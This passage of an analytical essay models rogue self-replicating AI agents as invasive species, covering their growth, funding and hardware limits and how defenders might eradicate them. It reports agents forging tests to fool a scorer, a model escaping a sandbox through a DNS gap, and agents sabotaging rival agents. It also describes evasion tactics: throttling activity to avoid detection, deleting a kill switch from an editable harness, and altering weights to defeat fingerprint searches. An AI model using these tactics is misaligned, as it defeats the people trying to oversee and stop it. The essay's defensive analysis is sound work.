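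Cotra is right that the agents had little reason to hide from people, so their openness is weak evidence that they couldn't have hidden. But they had a strong reason to deceive the scorer, and hundreds of them worked on it for days. They produced some obvious test forgeries, and the investigators found no sign that they had changed the records of their past actions. In July, at least, agents seem to have been much better at breaking into systems than at hiding what they had done.

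People who hunt agents have another advantage over trappers, because today's agents do much of their planning in words that whoever runs the model can read. This only helps while the agent's words match its plans and someone is monitoring the machine it runs on. No one is monitoring a copy on captured hardware. Even with full access to the transcripts, the investigators at OpenAI needed about $400,000 worth of computing credit to make sense of one week of activity.

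### Hiding slows growth

Animals that spend more effort on safety have fewer young. Liana Zanette and colleagues at the University of Western Ontario showed this in 2011 with wild song sparrows. They protected the nests from real predators with nets and electric fences, then played recordings of predators near some nests and of harmless animals near others. The sparrows that heard predators raised 40% fewer young over the season. They laid fewer eggs and brought less food to the chicks that hatched.

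Hiding also slows an agent's spread, because everything it needs to multiply leaves traces. Moving a large model produces traffic that a network's owner can see. The 54-gigabyte file that takes 7 minutes on a clear 1-gigabit line takes 12 hours if the agent uses only 1% of the line to avoid attention. Inference keeps an expensive processor busy, and the owner may notice the electricity bill or other work running slowly. An agent that ran only for eight hours each night would get a third as much done as one that ran all day. Renting a machine or buying inference creates an account and a payment record, and using many small accounts takes more work for each unit of computing.

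Some invented numbers show how this affects growth. Let *a* be an agent's level of activity, from 0 for silence to 1 for working flat out. Suppose that it makes *a* copies per day and that defenders remove it at a rate of 2*a*² per day. The square means that halving the activity cuts the risk to a quarter, as it might if small transfers disappear among ordinary ones while large transfers stand out. The net growth rate is then

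*r* = *a* − 2*a*²

| Activity | Copies made per day | Removals per day | Net rate *r* | What the population does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 | Halves every 17 hours |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Stays level |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.125 | +0.125 | Doubles every 5.5 days |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.02 | +0.08 | Doubles every 8.7 days |

If defenders are looking for them, agents that work at full activity would die out. The population grows fastest when agents work at a quarter of full activity, and it then doubles every 5.5 days. Without defenders, agents at full activity would double every 17 hours, about eight times faster. If the defenders became twice as good at finding agents, the best doubling time would rise to 11 days.

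Hidden copies also stop for reasons unrelated to detection, such as an owner wiping a machine or a payment card expiring. In this example, if each copy had about a one-in-eight chance of stopping this way each day, the population could not grow, however active the copies were. Most real machines are probably more stable than that.

The benefit of hiding depends on the risk of removal falling faster than activity. If removals rose in proportion to activity, a population that shrank at full activity would also shrink at lower activity, only more slowly. Nobody has measured which pattern better describes agents, and it probably varies from place to place. Large transfers and heavy computing are normal inside an AI company, so an agent could do a great deal there before it stood out. On a small firm's office network, a single copy of a large model might be the most conspicuous thing. An agent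 that disabled the monitoring, as in Cotra's scenario, could grow quickly without becoming easier to find.

Defenders who judge their progress by how many agents they catch could be badly misled. If the agents in the example realise that someone is hunting them and cut their activity from 100% to 10%, defenders would remove 99% fewer each day from a population of the same size. The population would seem almost gone, but it would have stopped shrinking and begun to double every nine days.

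## What limits the number of agents, if not food and territory?

A population that doubled every nine days would grow from one agent to more than a trillion in a year, so something would have to stop it long before then. A shortage of food or space usually limits animal populations, and the fifth expectation depends on agents having a similar limit that an observer could estimate in advance. Agents do need computing power, but the number that can run at once depends on how much it costs to rent, how large a capable model has to be and how well people guard their machines, all of which can change within months.

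### Eight mice a day

An animal burns energy even when it does nothing useful. A feral cat needs roughly 250 kilocalories a day, or about eight mice. If it finds no food, it lives off its fat and then its muscle, and dies within a few weeks. Survival time varies from less than a day for some shrews to half the year for a fat, hibernating bear, but biologists know roughly how long each species can last.

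A cat needs enough land to supply the mice it eats. Biologists call the area an animal regularly uses its home range. A cat's home range may be less than a hectare where people put out food, but it can be several hundred hectares in dry country. A population runs short of room when all the ranges that can feed an animal are in use.

Ecologists add this limit to their simple sum with the logistic equation:

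d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

*N* is the number of animals, *K* is the carrying capacity, and *r* is the net growth rate when there are too few animals for crowding to matter. The part in brackets is the share of the capacity still unused. Suppose *r* is 0.2 per year, as in the imaginary cat colony, and the land can support 200 cats. Then a colony of 20 grows by 3.6 cats a year, a colony of 100 by 10, and a colony of 180 by 3.6. Growth stops at 200, and a colony of 250 would shrink.

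Real populations are often less orderly. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen they depended on in winter. Three years later 42 were left.

The equation also fits some computer worms. A worm that picks targets at random increasingly hits machines it has already infected, so its growth rate per infected machine falls in proportion to the share of vulnerable machines still uninfected. The brackets in the equation represent that share. The Code Red worm infected about 359,000 machines in some 14 hours in July 2001, and researchers found that a logistic curve matched its spread well.

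### What a running copy uses

An agent's nearest equivalent to metabolism is inference, the computation that runs its model. A server with eight data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly a hundred times as much as a human body. If the server's rent goes unpaid or someone cuts the power, the agent stops at once. Unlike a starved animal, it can be restarted if its model has been stored, and storing a 54-gigabyte model costs only about a dollar a month.

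Processors are more like space than food. An agent doesn't use one up by running on it, so agents couldn't use up the world's hardware the way the reindeer used up the lichen on their island. But they could exhaust a source of income, for instance if a type of fraud became so common that people stopped falling for it.

The carrying capacity for agents is the number of copies whose machines they can pay for or take over. For agents that pay, it is roughly

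*K* = total income available to agents per day / cost of one copy per day

Both parts can change quickly, especially the hardware each agent needs. Goats, by comparison, can't adapt to living on a small fraction of the grass they eat now. An eight-GPU server can hold one copy of a model that needs all eight processors, four copies of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, or eight copies of the 27-billion-parameter one. If a model that fits on one processor becomes able to do what only the largest could do before, *K* rises eightfold without any new machines. It would rise further if models small enough for television boxes became good enough.

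### The rent on a server

Suppose renting a GPU costs $2 an hour. An eight-GPU server then costs 8 × $2 × 24 = $384 a day. A copy that occupies the whole server has to earn that much to keep running, and it can pay for another copy only with what it earns beyond that.

Current rents are higher. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average rent of $2.82 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that is still common in data centres. At that price, the server costs $541 a day. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found in October that the median advertised price, $3.53, was well above what customers were paying. By 28 November the H100 cost $2.95 an hour and the newer B200 $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not identify the source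 of its data. Eight B200s at that price would cost $1,828 a day.

The table shows how long a copy would need to save for another one if it starts each new copy with ten days' rent.

| Daily income of a copy | Time to fund another at $384 a day | Time to fund another at $541 a day |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 240 days | Never |
| $500 | 33 days | Never |
| $600 | 18 days | 92 days |
| $1,000 | 6 days | 12 days |

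A copy that earns $500 a day could fund a new one about every month at the lower rent, but would run out of money at the higher rent. The Qwen chain needed 54 minutes per copy, far less time than saving up for one would take, so income would limit how fast self-funding agents multiply.

Money may not be enough, either. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported in the spring that on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out. When the research firm looked for 64 H100s or the similar H200s, half the providers it asked had none left at all. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per GPU per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Customers typically pay a quarter of such a contract in advance, which for eight H100s at the March price comes to about $41,000. A newly escaped agent with a few thousand dollars might have been unable to rent any GPUs to run on.

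### Can an agent earn its keep?

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that could pay for their own operation without a human sponsor. They define breaking even as having enough expected income to cover inference, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Failures matter a lot because an agent that completes one job in ten has to pay for its work on all ten out of a single fee.

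There is little evidence that agents can meet this condition. Qu and colleagues mention one that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, enough to rent the $384-a-day server for less than two hours. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of the jobs to a professional standard. Models have improved a lot since then, so this figure is now a poor guide to what an agent could earn.

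Costs have been changing too. The Chinese company MiniMax reported that its M2.5 model could run for about a dollar an hour, or $24 a day. The blog writer's income would have covered that with almost $5 to spare, if the model could do the same work and the agent had no other expenses. Whether an agent can support itself on a given income therefore depends on the price of its inference.

Qu and colleagues answer sceptics that an agent does not need to be good at every kind of work. It could survive on one narrow trade, or work only when prices are favourable. They reasonably argue that some agents could support themselves this way, but a narrow trade can't support many. If the trade brings in $1 million a year, it pays for seven servers at $384 a day each.

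Agents would also face competition from lawful businesses. If a freely available model could earn much more than the rent on the machines it needs, companies would rent machines and run it themselves, which would push its earnings down and rents up. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, reports a version of this argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel reasons that if one H100 could run a software engineer as good as a human, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the price at the time. Less capable agents could then no longer afford to rent an H100.

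A rogue agent has no owner taking a share of its income, but it can't openly sign a contract or build a reputation under its own name. Crime would suit it better than lawful work, because lawful companies don't compete for criminal income. Qu and colleagues expect that even agents launched for harmless purposes may drift into fraud if fraud keeps paying more.

### Thousands or millions of copies?

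METR helped make self-funding agents a standard concern in AI safety. Its early paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes agents that make money through freelance work or cybercrime and use it to buy more computing power. It raises the question of what thousands or millions of copies might do with years of running time. The agents METR tested could complete only the easiest tasks. In 2024 METR developed the idea into its rogue replication threat model, in which agents outside human control acquire resources and multiply until they are very difficult to shut down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws on this work in warning that reliable self-replication would make ordinary safeguards, such as turning off servers, ineffective.

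At the current rent of $2.82 an hour per GPU, a thousand copies that each use one GPU would need an income of about $25 million a year. A million would need about $25 billion, roughly Anthropic's annualised revenue in the spring of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Copies that each use eight GPUs would need eight times as much.

Victims told the FBI they lost about $2.8 billion in 2024 to email fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier. If agents took over all of this fraud, the income would pay for roughly 110,000 copies running on one GPU each. It therefore seems possible for thousands of copies to pay for their own GPUs if agents become successful criminals, but millions seem out of reach on rented GPUs at today's prices unless agents find a much larger source of income.

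Several things that affect the carrying capacity have changed since METR set out the threat. SemiAnalysis' index price for an H100 fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $3.91 at the end of 2024, and has stayed close to $2.80 since the middle of 2025. Models that fit on one GPU can now break into computers and copy themselves, at least in tests. Lower prices and more capable small models raise the carrying capacity, while this year's shortage of machines lowers it.

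Income is still the biggest gap in the evidence. Nobody has documented an agent that supported itself for long by ordinary work. Qu and colleagues note that existing agents with their own wallets, such as those of Spore.fun, mostly depend on issuing joke cryptocurrencies. That income could end if one platform changed its rules or investors' tastes changed.

### Living on stolen machines

An agent that steals its computing power doesn't need to earn money to pay for it. Guan and colleagues point out that each extra machine costs the person who releases a worm nothing, because the machine's owner pays for the hardware and electricity. The carrying capacity is then the number of machines the agents can break into and keep.

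The need for GPUs adds a tighter limit. Only 5 of the 33 machines in the Toronto network counted as GPU machines. Copies on the other 28 had to send their inference requests elsewhere, and a single GPU can answer only so many at a time. The experiment could not show how much this limit matters, because the researchers served all inference from a shared pool of GPUs so that they could run several copies of the network at once. The worm therefore didn't run short of computing power when it captured few GPU machines, and the researchers acknowledge that it might have spread more slowly without the pool. In a separate test on real GPUs, the worm installed its model and started a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

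The worm's numbers rose in roughly a straight line and then levelled off, whereas a logistic population grows faster and faster until it reaches half its capacity. One possible reason is that the remaining targets became harder to infect as the number of copies grew. Code Red's targets did not get harder because they all shared the same flaw. The logistic equation is therefore a poor guide to how quickly agents would approach a limit, even when the limit is a known number of machines.

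Outside a laboratory, the limit would also change over time. Guan and colleagues added three machines whose flaws had become public only after the model's training ended. Given the published descriptions, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Whenever someone publishes a serious flaw, the number of machines such agents can take over may jump overnight, then fall over the following weeks as owners install the fix. A rabbit's food supply also varies with the season, but newly published information doesn't let rabbits eat plants they couldn't eat before.

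### Copies made of text

Copies that run on a provider's model don't need their own GPUs. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay from March 2026, describes the risk from agents like those built with OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became extremely popular early in the year. Each OpenClaw agent is distinguished from the others by about 50 kilobytes of text, which sets out its personality and instructions. An agent whose owner has left it logged in to a hosting company could set up a copy of itself on a new server overnight.

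Shortly before OpenClaw, *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues) considered agents that copy themselves while continuing to use a provider's model. Copying an agent's 50 kilobytes of text is easy, but it is hard to keep paying for the copy's inference every month.

These agents cost less to run than those that rent whole servers, because they pay only for the text they process. SemiAnalysis reported paying about $5 per million tokens on average. At that price, an agent that uses 2 million tokens a day would spend $10 a day. The $25 million a year that supports a thousand one-GPU copies would support almost 7,000 such agents. An idle agent would spend almost nothing, so an agent short of money could stop working for a month, whereas a cat has to keep eating.

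*Personality self-replicators* compares the likely harm from these agents to that of computer viruses, including scams, spam and wasted computing power. It does not consider the agents likely to threaten humanity's existence. This seems right for now, partly because the agents depend on so many companies.

| How the agent lives | What limits numbers | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Rents servers with money it earns | Income, rents and available servers | The server company, payment services |
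| Runs on stolen machines | Poorly protected machines, especially those with GPUs | The machine's owner, whoever runs the network |
| Rents inference from a model provider | Income and access to accounts | The model provider, the server company, payment services |

A model provider has to recognise an agent before closing the agent's account, and the agent may then be able to move to another provider. Agents could also switch to open-weight models, which many companies offer, although according to the essay's assessment in March, only the most sophisticated models could run such agents for long. Payment services can block a bank card fairly easily, but a cryptocurrency wallet is harder to freeze.

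The number of copies also depends on how they hold their money. Qu and colleagues describe a population that shares one wallet with its developer, who could stop all the copies by emptying it. If each copy had its own wallet, someone would have to cut them off one by one, but a copy that earned too little to cover its rent couldn't draw on the others' money.

An agent may combine these ways of operating. The Toronto worm's copies on weak machines also depended on a model running elsewhere, but no company could cut them off by closing an account, because the model ran on machines the worm had stolen.

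### Can anyone police the rental of large servers?

Some people argue that the risk of being detected limits the number of agents. In their view, an agent that rents a large server leaves a trail and needs a company willing to deal with it, and it becomes easier to notice as it rents more servers. *How do you shut down an escaped model?* quotes a sceptic who finds self-replicating agents an unconvincing threat because they would live on the fringes of society and constantly have to fight off efforts to find them and shut them down.

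This year's shortage strengthens that argument. SemiAnalysis found that server companies could choose their customers, that most of the large ones preferred contracts of at least a year, and that some no longer rented out single servers. These companies can now easily turn away an unknown customer who wants one machine by the hour and pays in cryptocurrency.

*How do you shut down an escaped model?* questions whether administrators at Amazon's cloud business would take a report of a rogue AI on their servers seriously, and whether they would have the legal right to remove it. The legal question seems easier, since cloud contracts usually let the company suspend customers who commit fraud or endanger others. Knowing which customer to suspend is harder, because an agent running an open-weight model to answer emails looks much like a start-up doing the same thing.

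An agent could also pay people to open accounts for it or set up a company, and it could spread its copies over dozens of small providers in different countries. Some providers have rented out eight-GPU servers while hardly checking who the customer was. Qu and colleagues list services that sell inference or computing power for cryptocurrency. The shortage has made some renters harder to trace, because customers have begun to sublet parts of the clusters they rent, according to SemiAnalysis. The company that owns a machine may then not know who is using it.

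Much of the disagreement is about whether success means making rogue agents rare or eliminating them. Checks on customers could probably keep rogue agents to a tiny share of the world's rented GPUs, because the agents would have to outbid lawful customers while hiding who they were. That would lower *K* a great deal, but not to zero. Qu and colleagues make the same distinction when they argue that central control affects how common such agents are but cannot rule them out. Air and colleagues warn that there is no single off switch once copies are running on scattered machines that nobody gave them. Checks on customers also do nothing about stolen machines, and might push more agents towards theft by making rent harder to pay.

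### Do agents fight over machines?

Animals that run short of something may compete in two ways. In what ecologists call contest competition, some animals get enough and the rest get none, as when a robin drives other robins out of its territory. Blowfly maggots on a carcass show the other kind, scramble competition. They all feed at once, and if there are too many, most may get too little to become adults. In experiments reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), AI agents behaved in ways that resemble both, although none of them was competing for a machine to run on.

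The "turf war" in the report involved three instances of the same Claude model, each with its own virtual machine. The researchers told each one to rewrite a program on a fourth, shared machine in a different programming language, and did not tell it about the others. The agents soon assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised malicious code as a rival's work.

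The agents fought over what the shared machine should run, and an agent that lost still had a machine of its own. The experiment therefore shows that agents have the skills to defend a territory, but not that they would do so to survive. The result also depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours.

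The agents fought once they had conflicting instructions, even though they had the same weights. During the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, many agents working on similar problems shared what they found and even sacrificed their own runs. Knowing two rogue agents' goals probably helps more in predicting whether they will fight over a machine than knowing whether one is a copy of the other.

In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They sent it automated requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. According to the report, copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, which can turn a mild shortage into a severe one. Rogue copies might similarly all go to the cheapest server company on the same day, and most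 would get nothing even if other companies had free machines.

Good coordination can keep copies from wasting effort on the same machine. In the Toronto worm, a copy reserved a target before attacking it and skipped machines that other copies had already captured. The researchers had built these rules into the harness, so this behavior is not evidence that agents would divide up territory by themselves.

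Malware already competes for machines. Mirai, which captured hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers in 2016, shut down rival malware on the devices it infected and closed some of the routes by which more could get in. Mirai's programmers wrote it to do this, but an agent might work out the same tactic for itself. It would also have more reason to use it, because a large model can fill a GPU's memory and leave no room for a second one. Two unrelated lines of agents on the same network might spend part of their effort removing each other.

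Agents that rent servers can compete without meeting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that copies that make money more efficiently will replace those that make less. If the rent on a server rose from $384 to $541 a day, copies earning $500 a day could no longer pay it, and those earning $1,000 could take over their servers. The number of agents might stay the same, but the next rise in rent would remove fewer of them.

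## Which methods of removing unwanted animals would work on agents?

Rising rents would remove only the agents that earn least. Removing the rest would take a deliberate campaign, and the sixth expectation is that such a campaign succeeds if people remove agents faster than the agents multiply. Pest controllers have tried to eradicate animal populations more than a thousand times. They usually succeed on islands and rarely on continents, and the reasons also matter for agents.

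### What eradication requires

Pest managers still use the conditions for eradication that two Australian scientists published in 1995. Bomford and O'Brien (2020), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, set out the same conditions and call three of them essential. People must remove the animals faster than they multiply, even when very few are left. No new animals can arrive. And every animal that can breed must be vulnerable to at least one method. If people can also detect the animals at low numbers, afford the campaign and get public and legal support, eradication may be a better choice than controlling their numbers indefinitely.

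The last few animals are the hardest to remove. Hunters took 12 years to clear the goats from New Zealand's Raoul Island, which covers less than 30 square kilometres, and the last goat alone took 1,000 hunter-days. The survivors of each year's hunt learned to avoid hunters and dogs. They also had more to eat as the plants grew back, and their birth rate doubled.

Even so, most campaigns to eradicate invasive vertebrates from islands succeed. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) counted 1,550 attempts on 998 islands. Of the completed attempts, 88% of 1,227 succeeded, excluding another 167 in which new animals later recolonized the island. Counting those 167 as failures lowers the rate to 78%. The true rate is probably lower still, because people tend not to report failures.

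Bomford and O'Brien knew of no campaign that had removed a well-established vertebrate pest from a continent. Pest controllers have since attempted eradication on ever larger islands and even on continents, according to PestSmart's *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* (2020). But Florida's Burmese pythons show how hard eradication on a mainland can be. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first ones, and there may now be tens of thousands, according to WUSF (2023), a Florida public radio station. The snakes rest about 86% of the time, are well camouflaged and seldom enter traps. The US Geological Survey considers it impossible to eradicate them across the region with existing tools.

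A company's network is like an island because one owner controls the connections and may search every machine. The internet is more like a continent because it has billions of devices and no one has the right to inspect them all.

### How much has to go each time

Suppose that a population grows by a factor *L* between one campaign and the next, and that each campaign removes a share *h* of it. A population of *N* then becomes *N* × *L* × (1 − *h*). It shrinks only if *L*(1 − *h*) is less than 1, which means that

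*h* > 1 − 1/*L*

A population that doubles every year has an *L* of 2, so each yearly campaign has to remove more than half of it. The table applies the formula to Bomford and O'Brien's growth rates for culled animals and to the growth rates of agents in the laboratory.

| Population | Time between campaigns | Growth factor *L* | Share to remove each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feral horses | A year | 1.20 | 17% |
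| Feral goats | A year | 1.75 | 43% |
| Feral pigs | A year | 1.86 | 46% |
| Toronto worm, doubling every 1.6 days | A week | 20.4 | 95% |
| Toronto worm, doubling every 1.6 days | A day | 1.54 | 35% |
| Qwen copies, doubling every 54 minutes | A day | About 100 million | 99.999999% |

To shrink the worm's population, weekly clean-ups would have to remove about 95% of it each time, while daily ones would have to remove only about 35%. Both remove about the same share over a week, but a poor daily clean-up would set defenders back much less than a poor weekly one. If the Qwen copies multiplied at the fastest rate the laboratory results allow, even daily clean-ups would fail, and defenders would need software that removes copies around the clock.

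The formula treats *L* as fixed, but the Raoul Island goats bred faster after each hunt. Agents might also multiply faster after a clean-up if it wipes the captured machines without fixing their flaws, because the surviving copies could easily capture those machines again.

A pest that multiplies quickly can still be eradicated. Bomford and O'Brien cite a comparison of campaigns in Britain, which eradicated muskrats and coypus but not mink. Mink breed more slowly than the other two but travel much further, so they are harder to surround. Agents would be difficult to remove because they can both multiply quickly and travel far. The Qwen chain got from Canada to India in under three hours.

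### Fences and quarantine

Dividing an area with fences so that hunters can clear it one section at a time is probably the animal-removal method that works best on agents. Fences are expensive and liable to fail, but a company can divide its network with a few commands. It can disconnect one office, wipe the machines there, and move on to the next. In a disconnected office, a copy that carries its own weights keeps running but cannot spread, and a copy that depends on a provider stops because it can't reach its model.

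Containment depends on closing every gap. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got out of a training sandbox that was supposed to be offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the agent had found a hole in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. How much a narrow gap slows an escape depends on the agent's size. At 100 kilobits per second, a 54-gigabyte model would take 50 days to get through, but the 50 kilobytes of text that make up an OpenClaw agent would take 4 seconds.

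Fences also don't help when people release new animals on the other side. Bomford and O'Brien report that recreational hunters are thought to have released goats in Australia so they could hunt them, and they doubt that anyone can eradicate feral cats where people keep cats as pets. California has reported eradicating the oriental fruit fly 15 times. Open-weight models likewise let anyone start another rogue agent, on purpose or through carelessness. A company might keep new rogue agents off its own network, but nobody can keep them off the whole internet.

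The most drastic quarantine would be to switch the internet off. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines this option for an agent that has spread worldwide and threatens a catastrophe. It also considers specialised AI and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a huge area. A shutdown would halt the spread and cut off copies that depend on a provider. But it would do more harm to hospitals and banks than to the agents, and defenders could not send out fixes while it lasted. Copies that carry their own weights would still be running when the connections came back.

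### Responding early

Bomford and O'Brien advise starting removal as soon as possible after a pest arrives, while it still occupies a small area and before people get used to it. Speed matters more with agents, because a population that doubles every 1.6 days grows by about half each day.

A fast response requires stopping an agent as well as noticing it. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). In that time, the Qwen chain would have made two copies and most of a third.

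Governments may lose much more time working out what they are dealing with when agents attack than when an animal escapes. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue agents, participants played senior US security officials advising the president. A key need was to establish who was behind the attack, a question that doesn't arise with an escaped python. A foreign state, a criminal gang or nobody at all could be behind an attack by agents, and the right response depends on which it is. A network's owner can disconnect an infected machine before anyone knows the answer, so it would help to settle in advance who may do that.

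### Hunters and bounties

Florida pays people to hunt pythons. *Python Hunting*, a 2025 law article by Stone and Stone, proposes similar bounties for abandoned AI. The bounties are meant for machines with bodies, such as delivery robots, driverless taxis and military drones, that keep operating after their owners abandon them. Each machine would carry a tag, and its owner would pay a licence fee based on how hard it would be to catch. Whoever captured the machine after it was abandoned would collect the money. Stone and Stone call Florida's bounties somewhat effective but think the state is losing its fight against the snakes.

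Bounties work much less well for software than for animals because a copy of an agent's files, unlike a dead python, doesn't prove that anything has been removed. The hunter may have left the agent running, and could make more copies to claim more bounties. A workable scheme would have to pay for something harder to fake, such as confirmation from a machine's owner that an intruder had been there and was gone.

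Hunters would also need permission to enter other people's computers. Entering without it is usually a crime, even to remove an intruder. Police can ask a court for permission, as the FBI did in December 2023 to delete malicious software from hundreds of American routers whose owners had not known about the infection. But the fix was not permanent, because restarting a router could leave it open to reinfection.

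Another of the article's ideas suits software better. To decide whether a machine is abandoned, a regulator could require its registered owner to give it an instruction. If the machine did not carry it out in time, the owner would have failed to show control. The same test would work on a company's agents and could run every hour. The test would miss unregistered agents, and an agent trying to avoid attention could pass by obeying.

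Hunters on some islands put radio collars on "Judas goats", which lead them to the last wild herds. Defenders could likewise leave a captured agent running under observation to see which machines it contacts. This might have worked very well on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since about 1,200 of them used one message board. The method fails with feral pigs, which are less sociable than goats, and it would fail with copies of an agent that never communicate with each other.

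### Securing the machines

Changing the habitat can remove unwanted animals without anyone having to find them. PestSmart calls the worldwide eradication of rinderpest, a deadly cattle virus, probably the most remarkable success of all. Vets achieved it largely by vaccinating cattle, which left the virus with too few animals to infect. Similarly, installing security fixes and changing weak passwords could leave rogue agents with too few computers to break into.

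Let *R* again be the average number of working copies that one copy makes before it stops. If owners secure a share *s* of the vulnerable machines, an agent that tries machines at random succeeds that much less often, and *R* falls to *R*(1 − *s*). The population starts to shrink when

*s* > 1 − 1/*R*

Owners would have to secure a third of the machines at an *R* of 1.5, and 80% at an *R* of 5. The formula has the same form as the one for removal, and vets use it to estimate what share of a herd to vaccinate.

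Securing machines works against hidden copies of an agent as well as conspicuous ones, because both need new machines to spread to. It also makes the results of other methods last, since an agent can't retake a wiped machine by the same route. But it doesn't remove copies that are already running, so defenders still have to delete those or wait for them to stop.

The calculation assumes that a secured machine stays secure. That was roughly true for Code Red, which depended on a single flaw. The Toronto worm could choose among many flaws and often exploited newly published ones, so closing one might only have made it try another. Some machines, such as cheap television boxes, will never be secure, because their makers seldom issue updates and most owners wouldn't install them.

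### Cutting off accounts and money

Towns that want fewer strays lock their bins, which keeps food from all strays without anyone having to identify them. A model provider or payment service can't cut off rogue agents this way, because it must first tell them apart from its customers.

Suppose a provider serves a million agents, 100 of which are rogue, and has a test that recognises 90% of rogue agents and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones. The test would flag 90 rogue agents and about 10,000 lawful ones, or about 111 lawful agents for each rogue. Bomford and O'Brien describe a similar problem with muskrat trapping in Britain, which caught seven other animals, including otters and water voles, for every muskrat. They doubt that people would accept such a ratio today. A provider could instead investigate each flagged account before closing it, which would take time but spare most lawful customers.

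Providers would also have to share what they know, or an agent that lost one account could move to another provider. Even an agent with nowhere to run may only be dormant if its files remain on a prepaid server.

### Stopping every copy from one place

Unlike a trapper dealing with a city's rats, a developer can come close to stopping all the agents on its own servers at once. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Qwen model needed about 100 times as long to make a copy.

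凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how Control Room works. Other models monitor the reasoning and actions of each model in training. If they detect a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks this mark and rejects the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them at every request. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until Control Room is working again.

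This last feature is a sensible response to September's failure, when the automatic stop didn't work and the run continued. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but models that serve customers have separate arrangements. It also can't help if nobody recognises the problem. In July OpenAI took twelve days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, so a faster stop would have saved only the last few minutes.

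Whether agents can be stopped centrally depends mainly on where their weights are. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that in July somebody could ultimately have unplugged the machines that held the agents' weights. Nobody can do that to copies spread across captured servers. If a model's weights are public, its developer has no central way to stop it.

On 18 September, California's governor ordered officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models, and a bill in Congress would let the secretary of homeland security order that a dangerous system be slowed or shut down. Stan reports that experts told Bloomberg that large models run in data centres around the world and that a company may not control all of them. Stone and Stone compare kill switches with sterilising animals before sale, and concede that a switch may not be enough if a system has "evolved"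 to avoid it. An agent might not have to evolve, because if the switch is part of the harness and the agent can edit its harness, it can quickly delete the switch.

### One countermeasure for every copy

Identical copies of an agent share the same weaknesses, so a method that reliably stops one should stop them all. The closest equivalent in pest control is poison, which accounts for 95% of the successful rat eradications that Spatz and colleagues recorded. But individual rats differ, and pest controllers can't test a poison on the same rats they are hunting. Defenders who have captured one copy of an agent can run it in a closed laboratory and try countermeasures on it thousands of times.

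A countermeasure that fails on some copies can still eliminate a population if defenders repeat it often enough. The message in the earlier example stops 60% of the copies that read it. If defenders can get it to every copy, each use leaves 40% of the population, so the population keeps shrinking if it grows by a factor of less than 2.5 between uses. Copies that double every 1.6 days take 2.1 days to grow that much. If defenders sent the message every three days, the population would still grow, but if they sent it daily, they would reduce a million copies to fewer than one in about a month.

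Getting the message to every copy may be the hard part. An agent that reads web pages or email will meet text that defenders have planted, but an agent that exchanges notes only with other copies might not. Defenders could instead look for the weights themselves. Each file has a fingerprint, a short number calculated from its contents, and a network's owner can search every disk for it. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, though, so an agent could defeat the search without affecting its own abilities. (A search that looked for approximate matches would be harder to fool, and slower.)

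The countermeasure also fails against copies that differ in a way that protects them, such as having a note that warns them to ignore the message, and against copies that are switched off and so can't read it.

### Knowing when the last one has gone

Pest controllers can't tell directly whether an eradication is complete. Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* explains that finding no survivors doesn't mean there are none, and that the only way to become more certain is to search the whole area carefully.

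Suppose that one survivor remains and that each search has a probability *p* of finding it. If the searches are independent, the probability that all *n* of them miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

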